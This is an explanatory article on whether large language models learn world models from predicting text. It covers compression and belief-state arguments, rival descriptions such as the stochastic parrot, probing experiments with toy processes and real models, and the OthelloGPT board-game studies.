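# Large language models as world models steered into narrow tasks: the argument, the evidence and the question of myopia

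## The claim, its parts and its rivals

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of human writing, to continue a piece of text. The same model can translate a contract, play a doctor taking a patient's history and complete a half-finished chess game, without any change to the network. One explanation is that the writing came from many people describing one world, and learning to predict it left a single structured model of that world inside the network. On this view, a prompt (the text a user supplies) only points the world model at a narrow task for a while. Some of its supporters add that the temporary focus is a form of myopia, meaning that the language model does not look ahead past the present step, or has no goals beyond it.

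Researchers disagree about nearly every part of this claim. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether language models understand and whether they have world models as open questions, and it distinguishes three levels of evidence: behaviour, internal representations and mechanisms.

### How a language model works, and how researchers look inside

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its training task, in the plain wording of Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), is to guess the next word "from a bunch of previous words". More exactly, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token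 that the model had rated at 0.5 costs 0.69, and one that it had rated at 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The guesses multiply:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that assigned every next token the correct probability would therefore also assign every possible document the correct probability. This is why some people think next-token prediction could teach a network about more than spelling and grammar.

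Most current language models are transformers. As Andreas (2024) outlines in *Language Models as World Models*, a transformer assigns a vector, a long list of numbers, to each word of the input and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position. The vector at one position, updated layer by layer, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

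This training produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to help anyone. All later training is called post-training. It works by imitation of examples or by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, said that the network learns to predict in the first stage and that people use the second to communicate what they want from it, including guardrails.

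Researchers train a probe to find out what a vector encodes. For a story that mentions a door, Andreas freezes the language model, takes one of its internal vectors, and trains one small matrix to predict from that vector whether the proposition "the door is locked" holds at that point in the story. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the state of the door itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the language model. Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can intervene by editing the vector so that it encodes an unlocked door and checking whether the continuation changes to match.

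### Three things people call a world model

The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of "world model", and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says the term's many uses hide as much as they reveal. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic World Modeling* that researchers can report strong progress under one reading of the term while their results cannot be compared under another. Three senses of the term matter for language models.

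The oldest meaning of "world model" is a simulator of how states change under action. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990, with networks that predicted future states and helped train agents. In 2018, he and David Ha had agents learn to drive virtual cars and play video games inside simulations that the agents' own networks generated. Formally, such a model has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, and a transition function that takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state. An agent plans by querying the transition function repeatedly before acting.

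A second sense asks only for a representation of how things currently stand. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make it precise and deliberately leave actions out. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room w into an image α(w), the first part of the network turns the image into activations f₁(α(w)), and a simple function g reads something off those activations. The network contains a world model if what g reads off matches a simple description φ of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan:

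g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

This would be empty without restrictions on g, since some function can always extract something, so g has to come from a simple class, such as the linear functions. The world model also counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same thing straight from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of gender distinctions and of countries and their capitals, so finding such a map inside a network that takes those counts as input does not show that the network learned it. Li and colleagues also do not treat good performance as sufficient. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a look-up table, and they see little use in crediting it with a model of the game.

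The third sense is a store of general knowledge, such as what contracts usually contain, which symptoms go together and how people react to bad news. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says it is broadly accepted that language models excel at compressing human *linguistic* knowledge, and treats a model that generalises to the physical world as a further goal.

The term "world model" can also become too broad to be worth arguing over. *From Tokens to States* (2026) casts every language model as a world model of the first kind by treating the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and appending that token as the transition. The construction is valid, but appending a token requires no knowledge of doctors or chess. Whatever the network has learned is in its choice of token, which this formalism assigns to the agent rather than the world. Zhu (2026) offers a more informative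 reading in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Where text records actions and then their results, learning to predict the text amounts to learning both how people behave and how the world responds. Zhu warns that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

A more practical way to sort candidate world models is by the questions they can be used to answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale that Andreas proposed, using the solar system as the example. A look-up table returns stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to each other later. Only a simulator that includes gravity can predict what would happen to the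 Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

### Sutskever's statement and its critics

The best-known version of the claim comes from a conversation between Sutskever and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4's release in March 2023. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he granted that training looks on the surface like learning statistical correlations in text, but argued that to compress those correlations really well, the network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". He described the text as "actually a projection of the world". On this view, better prediction means a more accurate representation of the world behind the text. His example was the last page of a detective novel, where the detective is about to name the culprit and the next word is the name.

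Sutskever's claim extends to people's "hopes, dreams and motivations", but the evidence he offered was a single unit in one network. Years earlier, OpenAI had trained the network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and the unit turned out to track whether a review was favourable. Li and colleagues accept this unit as a world model in their sense, a model of the writer's state of mind.

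Mitchell contrasts him with two prominent critics. Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, attributes the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of memorized training text. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. Mitchell also cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could, with enough data and computation, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

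Part of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. At Brown University in April 2026, LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. This is exactly the first sense. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also wants more than a representation. When Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark claimed to have found "literal world models" of space and time in language models, Marcus, in *Muddles about Models*, had little doubt about the results but rejected the label, because correlations are not causal models. His standard comes from older AI, and in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the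 world* he gives the example of Alan Turing's chess program, which was built around an explicit model that it updated after every move.

Researchers who train probes mostly work with the second sense. A network that kept an accurate record of every piece on a chessboard but could not work out what follows from an untried move would satisfy Li and colleagues but fail LeCun's test. Sutskever's "compressed" representation of people and their situations sounds like the third sense, although Mitchell takes him to be claiming the full causal kind.

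Clearer definitions would not end the dispute, however. Kambhampati's account conflicts with the second sense as well as the first, because retrieval from remembered text needs no representation of the situation at hand. LeCun also objects to the data, because he thinks world models must learn from video, audio and other sensory input, which text cannot replace. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) holds a similar view. He finds language models useful for studying how people process language, but counts world modelling among the abilities that language alone does not supply. Both main parties had a stake in the dispute. Sutskever was presenting his company's new product, and LeCun chairs a start-up, AMI Labs, that has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative.

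### Four links that can fail separately

The view from the opening is a chain of four claims.

1. Predicting text can recover structure of the world that the text describes.
2. Trained models contain such structure, and they use it.
3. A prompt selects a task from this structure without changing it.
4. This selection is a form of myopia.

Link 1 is about what is possible in principle. One argument for it is the collective world model hypothesis, according to which language already pools what many people have perceived. Link 2 is about actual networks, and it can fail even if link 1 holds, because a network may learn something easier instead. Mitchell's example is an image classifier for skin lesions. The photographs showed the lesions, but the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, since rulers appeared more often next to malignant ones.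 Link 2 also has two halves, and evidence for the first doesn't establish the second without an intervention.

Link 3 is partly true by construction, because a prompt changes only the activations, not the weights. It is an open question whether there is one structure to select from. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a unified system as one where different queries would decode a single internal model into images, state descriptions or proposed actions. The translator, the doctor and the chess player might draw on shared representations like that, or they might be three separate bodies of knowledge in the same network. Post-training complicates matters because it does change the weights, so whoever prompts a chatbot is steering a model that its developers have already steered.

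Link 4 joins narrowness and short-sightedness, but a task can be narrow in subject and still extend over a long time. Finishing a chess game, for example, involves only chess but rewards looking many moves ahead. "Myopia" may mean computing nothing about the future, being optimised only for the next prediction, or choosing outputs without regard to their effects. Chu and colleagues classify token-by-token generation as fast, one-step prediction without a multi-step plan, but this is a category in their taxonomy, not a measurement. Link 4 could also hold without the first two links, since a look-up table is extremely short-sighted but contains no world model in either of the first two senses.

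### Rival descriptions

Four other descriptions of language models compete with this one. They overlap, and different ones might fit different parts of the same network.

The oldest rival is the statistical mimic, or "stochastic parrot", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined in 2021. On this view, a model reproduces patterns of wording without reference to meaning, so it should do well where the usual wording is right and fail where the situation calls for something else. Andreas gives an example from 2020, in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continued a short story where Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. GPT-3 wrote that he will get a top, and had Janet say she would get him one. The continuation stays on topic and has the right person speaking, but it makes no sense. Andreas adds that newer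 models handle this example, and that it has become harder to maintain that models merely manipulate strings as they tell long stories about invented worlds.

Others describe the network as a collection of local rules, or a "bag of heuristics". Such rules allow more than mimicry, since they can apply to text that nobody has written before, but on this view they don't form one consistent whole. If this is right, the network should give contradictory answers to questions whose answers ought to agree, and fail abruptly after small changes. Mitchell reports an older example of abrupt failure, in which a system that had mastered the video game Breakout collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) she suggests that a large network can hold so many rules that it behaves as if it had a world model until the situation becomes novel enough.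 If so, high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence for choosing between the two descriptions. She also thinks that people use a mixture of world models and heuristics.

A third rival holds that the network mainly models authors and characters. Sutskever's account of the base model is close to this view. He describes it as predicting how a random piece of internet text with a given beginning would go on. Asked to play a doctor, such a model produces what a doctor in that kind of text would write. Its accuracy should then depend on who seems to be writing. A prompt in the style of a careless forum post would get a careless answer even if the network could produce a better one, and a chess game between apparent beginners would continue with beginners' moves. This is compatible with a world model, since an author's beliefs are part of the world, but it means that the model's knowledge affects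 the output only through its prediction of what the author would write.

The last description, of an agent shaped by reward, rests on post-training. In 2023 Sutskever said that post-training taught the network no new knowledge, only what people want it to be. The balance between pretraining and post-training may have shifted since. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* quotes him as saying that companies now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though his source was "what people say on Twitter". He added that reinforcement learning yields relatively little learning for the computation it uses. If a model is shaped mainly by reward, its habits should persist across very different prompts and follow what earned a high score, even where ordinary text would continue differently. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, training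 would also favour outputs that lead to it many steps later, which is hard to reconcile with link 4. A base model has had none of this training, so comparing it with its post-trained version is the obvious way to look for these effects.

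## How predicting text could recover a model of the world

Link 1 is the claim that predicting text can recover structure of the world behind it. Its defenders often rely on Sutskever's intuition that good prediction requires recovering that structure. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this type of intuition natural but not formal. A formal version starts with the loss, the number that training minimizes.

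### Prediction as compression

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average penalty per token over a text of N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σₜ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Taking logarithms to base 2 converts the loss to bits, which lets us also read it as a measure of compression. According to Claude Shannon's information theory, a sender and receiver who share a predictive model can encode a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so likelier tokens get shorter codes. A token with probability 0.5 takes one bit. The total loss over a text is therefore the size of the compressed file (leaving out the model itself), and a network that lowers its loss has found a shorter code for its training data.

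The process that produces the text sets a limit on how short the code can get. If Q is the true distribution and P is the model's, then

expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q ‖ P)

The entropy, H(Q), is randomness that no predictor can remove. Training can reduce only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Q ‖ P), which is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities and is zero only if P and Q agree.

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Zeros and ones are equally common, so a predictor that only counts them has an average loss of 1 bit per token. The loss falls to 0.92 bits if the predictor also uses the previous token, 0.67 with the previous two, and 0.33 with the previous three. This is the minimum, because only one token in three is random.

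The same example shows a gap in the compression argument. Only six three-token strings ever occur, and each one determines the position in the cycle, so a table with six entries predicts as well as a model that has learned the cycle. Compression favors learning the underlying process only when a table would be too large, which is true of natural language even for short contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token contexts, and most longer contexts never occur twice. A network with a limited number of weights predicts better by learning any regularity that covers many contexts, and regularities of the world are good candidates.

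Grammar, clichés and the layout of web pages also make text predictable, and the training loss counts all bits equally, whatever their source. The culprit's name in Sutskever's detective novel accounts for only a few of the many thousands of bits needed to encode the text. Compression therefore gives training an incentive to capture the world, but the incentive to capture any particular fact may be weak.

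### What an ideal predictor has to keep track of

Shai and colleagues describe such processes as hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens. The zero-one-random process has three hidden states, one for each phase of the cycle. Someone who knows the cycle but not the current phase can assign a probability to each phase, and this distribution is called the belief state.

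Each token x changes the belief state by Bayes' rule. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. A belief state η, written as a row of probabilities, then becomes

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing x at all.

Before any observation, each phase has probability 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 0. The 0-phase always emits a 0, so it contributes 1/3. The random phase emits a 0 half the time and contributes 1/6, and the 1-phase contributes nothing. Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the 1-phase comes next and 1/3 that the cycle restarts with the 0-phase. The same calculation works for other short histories.

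| Tokens seen | Next phase is 0 | Next phase is 1 | Next phase is random | Next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

With no observation, the next token is 0 with probability 1/2. After "0, 1" the probability is again 1/2, but now the phase is certain, so the token after next must be 0. Without any observation, that token is uncertain too. A predictor that stored only the probabilities for the next token would confuse the two situations and predict less accurately one step later. This is the core of the formal argument for link 1. The loss at each position scores only one token, but keeping it low at every position requires keeping all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

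For recurrent networks, which carry a single summary of the past from step to step, this follows from a theorem that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield published in 2001. A transformer has a way out, because attention lets later positions go back to the earlier ones and work out the phase again. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test. (Whether transformers compute things at one position for the benefit of later ones, which researchers call pre-caching, is a further question.)

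They trained small transformers on two processes for which no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional residual stream to the belief states reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, also appeared on held-out data, and collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. But Mess3 can't settle the main question, because its next-token probabilities already determine the belief state.

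The other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction. The distances between belief states in the network's representation closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that did not affect its next-token prediction. No single layer contained the whole structure, and the researchers had to combine all the layers to find it. This makes sense if the last layer needs only the information that the next token depends on.

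This is a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, and it includes uncertainty about the world's state. In a game such as Othello, where the moves so far fix the position, the belief state is the board. But the processes in this experiment had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without any linear representation of belief. The linear structure therefore results from training, and good prediction alone doesn't guarantee it.

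### From toy processes towards language

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each update starts from the result of the one before, while attention combines all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how small transformers trained on Mess3 get around this. Attention starts from the belief one would have with no context and adds an independent correction for each earlier token:

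P(S now) + Σₛ [P(S now | token at position s) − P(S now)]

The formula predicts that attention should fall off exponentially with distance, and the measured weights did. The corrections leave out how earlier tokens interact, so the result is not yet the right belief state, but the feed-forward step after attention moves it close. Shai and colleagues had found the belief states in 2024 without showing how the network computes them. This result explains part of that computation for one family of processes.

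A larger obstacle is that a probability for every possible state of a realistic world would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks save space by splitting the world into parts. They ran five independent processes side by side and merged the five outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the parts. A joint belief over all five processes would take 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take 10. The trained network used about 10. When the researchers made the parts depend on each other, networks still represented them separately early in training, which made predictions less accurate, and only gradually added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. If large models share this bias, they should be better at facts about individual things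 than at how those things depend on each other.

Splitting also works less well when the observer can't see everything. In a calculation with two interacting agents, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) finds that an observer who sees both agents' symbols can track them separately in 8 dimensions. If either agent's symbols are hidden, the belief spreads over 75 joint states and takes 22 dimensions, even though the observer has less information. Written text leaves out most of what happened, so cases where the agents can be tracked separately may be the exception.

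None of these networks was trained on human text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted each of six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov process. They used 40 processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and linear probes then recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different belief, the predictions moved towards those implied by that belief. Editing in a random belief did not have this effect.

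This result is striking for models not trained on the task, but it has two weaknesses. The models typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. Probes also scored surprisingly high on most sequences that had only short-range structure, so the high R² values partly reflect something other than belief tracking. Balcells and colleagues leave unresolved whether the part of the belief that goes beyond the next token, which the formal argument depends on, affects any later prediction.

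In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a Gemma model write ordinary prose while he pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction wandered around a ring as the text went on. He then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this prose. A probe recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with R² = 0.49. A control network, trained on text with the same eight directions but random jumps between them, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction from the text's wording. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of how one direction follows another.

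When a real model processes real text, nobody knows what the hidden variables are. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together behave like a probability distribution over a few alternatives. Five of the 13 candidates passed the main test, in which the mixture had to predict the next token better than any single feature did. The paper is inconsistent about whether one of three random comparison groups passed as well. Only one of the five responded to steering, and its alternatives seemed to be first, second and third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. The case for belief states gets weaker as the setting gets closer to ordinary language, partly because the true beliefs are harder to compute.

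### A model of people's models

In ordinary text, the hidden process includes the people who wrote it. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) builds its account around this and distinguishes two types of world model. A Type 1 world model is one that an agent learns from its own perception and action and uses to predict and plan. A Type 2 world model is a structured body of knowledge about things and their relations that need not come from any one agent's experience. Language models are a puzzle because they have no body with which to learn a Type 1 model and no access to the world from which to learn a Type 2 model.

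The collective world model hypothesis is their solution. People with bodies learn Type 1 models, and by talking to each other they encode these models in language. The language model then decodes the text. In symbols,

{z₁, …, z_K} → m → z_LM

where z₁ to z_K are the internal representations of K people, m is the text and z_LM is the language model's representation. The result looks like a Type 2 model, but Taniguchi and colleagues call its objectivity "pseudo-objective", since it aggregates many subjective views.

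Taniguchi and colleagues illustrate the encoding step with a naming game between two agents who look at the same object. The speaker proposes a name that suits its own representation of the object. The listener accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the name fits the listener's representation, and then they swap roles. Earlier work proved that repeated play is equivalent to the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate. The names therefore come to reflect what both agents have observed, although neither has access to the other's mind. In a 2023 experiment, the game's acceptance rule predicted people's choices well. Taniguchi and colleagues say it is an open question whether real communication in a society works this way.

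The decoding step is harder to defend. They argue that because text is the only channel between people and the language model, a model that predicts text well must develop a structure that "necessarily mirrors" that of people's representations. They point to older systems of word vectors, in which subtracting "UK" from "London" and adding "France" gives roughly "Paris".

Learning to predict text does not necessarily recover the process that produced it. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate exactly the same sequences. The sequences determine only the distinctions that make a difference to later tokens. Imagine a mirror image of our world in which people also swap the words "left" and "right". Its libraries would be word for word identical to ours, so a network could not learn from any amount of text which of the two worlds the text described. It could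 learn that the heart is on the left and that most people write with the right hand, but not which side "left" is.

The argument that text is the only channel also counts against the hypothesis, because whatever people never put into words is lost. Even where the text does determine the structure, the argument concerns an ideal predictor, and a real network may learn something simpler. A more defensible version is that training can recover the parts of people's models that leave traces in text, if those traces improve prediction enough. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited.

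### Error, fiction and disagreement

Another difficulty for the collective picture is that people contradict each other, make mistakes and invent things, so a network that averaged their claims would end up with nonsense. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that prediction discourages averaging. A single document usually has an author with particular beliefs and aims, and a model predicts the text better if it infers them. For example, to continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" well, a model has to predict what else someone with this belief would say.

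Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and one third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article was a list of ten propositions by one author, with no indication of who had written it. Andreas trained a recurrent network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. After five tokens of an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-articles, 89% of its output consisted of A-propositions. Similarly, fixing the value of the unit that tracked the sentiment of Amazon reviews controlled whether the generated reviews were favourable.

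Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a language model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition, and that beliefs belong to the authors it models in context. This explains how a network could still learn a good deal from a corpus full of errors, since it can attribute errors to types of author instead of averaging them with the truth. In an example from Andreas, GPT-3 wrote that a physicist called Pat correctly predicted that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When he changed the prompt so that Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. The same account covers fiction, because a document can also be consistent with an invented world.

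However, the loss does not mark any author as the reliable one. In the toy encyclopedia, A-authors and B-authors have equal standing, and the network imitates the contradictory authors just as faithfully. If true beliefs have an advantage, it must come from somewhere else. Perhaps true statements are consistent with each other across more documents and therefore take less capacity to encode together, but popular errors are also consistent with each other.

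### Joining facts from separate documents

Authors write from what they know, and some facts can be inferred only by combining many of their statements. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn such facts through training. In their best-known task, they further trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about five places with made-up names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave a distance or direction to a known city, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away and the researchers added noise to the distances, so no single statement revealed where a place was.

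They then asked the model what City 50337 (Paris) was, with no statements in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. On average over ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time. When asked about local food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, though it had not been trained on either kind of question.

Other tasks had different hidden facts. A model trained on pairs of inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write the function as Python code, and could also invert it. Another model learned the bias of a coin from single flips. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities that the trained models assigned were enough to sort 22 of the 24 models correctly by their coin's bias.

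Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 then essentially failed at the city and coin tasks. This suggests that the trained models had combined the evidence during training rather than recalling individual statements when questioned. But the researchers hadn't tried to optimize the prompting, and GPT-4 did better with this method in preliminary trials. After training, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and one task also worked with Llama 3.

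Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially when the hidden structure is complex. In one task, where two unnamed functions alternated, the model beat the baseline but still did poorly. The city task is also easier in one respect than anything link 1 requires, because GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris and Sydney were. It shows that training can use scattered hints to place a new point on a map the model already has, but not how the model acquired that map. Ordinary training data also rarely contains thousands of hints about the same unknown under the same name.

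### Objections from meaning and missing experience

The best-known argument against link 1 is that text contains the wrong kind of information. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish form, the observable signs of language, from meaning, the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn this relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and eventually impersonates one of the two people. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

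Bender and Koller's claim is about what form can teach in principle, so pointing out that the octopus saw too little text, and that the web has plenty about bears and sticks, doesn't answer it. Andreas gives a better reply, which is that a speaker's intention is one of the causes of what the speaker writes, so a predictor gains by representing it. His encyclopedia shows this on a small scale. The mirror world shows the limit of this reply, since a network could have every relation right and still have nothing that ties "left" to a side. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with data about something else. Web text contains many such pairs, like programs next to their output and place names next to coordinates. Whether a coordinate written in digits counts as something outside language is partly a matter of definition.

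Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans raise a different objection in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They think it is a mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents in their own right, and compare them instead to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. But link 1 doesn't require an agent. A map also summarises what many surveyors found, and can still be accurate. (Shalizi co-authored the theorem behind the belief-state argument, so he is hardly committed to the view that prediction needs no structure.) Their view does imply that such a technology depends on its contributors, so if nearly all of them share an error, predicting their text offers no way to discover it.

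Tenenbaum's claim that language alone does not supply world modelling is closer to the collective world model hypothesis than it looks, because in both accounts people do the original modelling and training recovers some of the results. Recovering those results doesn't give a language model the ability to model an unfamiliar situation. The best counter-evidence comes from Treutlein and colleagues' unnamed functions and Balcells and colleagues' invented processes, where the models learned much of a structure that was new to them. But both are very small worlds, and several thousand letters is a lot of evidence about a process with a handful of hidden states.

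LeCun now argues that text cannot replace video, audio and other sensory input, because there is so much that people never write down. Hardly anyone records, for example, how an egg feels just before it cracks. In reply, Taniguchi and colleagues cite findings that language models trained only on text acquire representations that correspond to vision and hearing, and that representations learned from language and from images seem to converge. They also cite work that found language models to be unreliable simulators of the world.

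LeCun also requires a world model to predict the result of an imagined action, and a model that predicts text well can get this wrong. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mostly to their sickest patients, so that patients on the drug die more often than others. A model that predicts the case notes well has to reproduce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show what the drug would do for a particular patient. A large corpus may well contain that information too, in textbooks and reports of clinical trials, but the model can predict the notes without connecting them to it.

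## Board games as a controlled test

It is hard to use ordinary text to check whether a network has learned a model of the world, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a page of prose. In a board game, anyone can compute the exact position from the list of moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess for this reason. The network receives only the moves, and researchers can then compare its internal representations with the actual board positions.

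### Training on lists of moves

The best-known experiment uses Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another of the player's discs enclose a straight line of opposing discs, which then change colour. One move can recolour discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times. The position can be worked out from the list of moves, but only by tracking these changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a move's legality depends on the whole board and not on any simple feature of the previous move.

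For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a learned world model discussed earlier.) Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four centre squares start out full. The training data contained only sequences of moves, with no explicit information about the board or how squares such as B4 and C4 were related.

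In games it had not seen, OthelloGPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02%. A third copy was trained on about 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

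### Reading the board

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from OthelloGPT's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on a network with random weights, whose activations still contain some information about the moves. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but about 26% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board nonlinearly.

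In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls being unimpressed, because OthelloGPT's activations might have been only a compressed list of the moves. The probe had a hidden layer and might have learned to work out the board from that list. The same kind of probe failed on the random network, which partly answers this objection, but training might only have made the list of moves easier to read. Another check is a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels. If it learns them about as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Shai and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling which belief belonged to which input.

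Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved the problem in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white never got above 75%. Always choosing the most common colour for that square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

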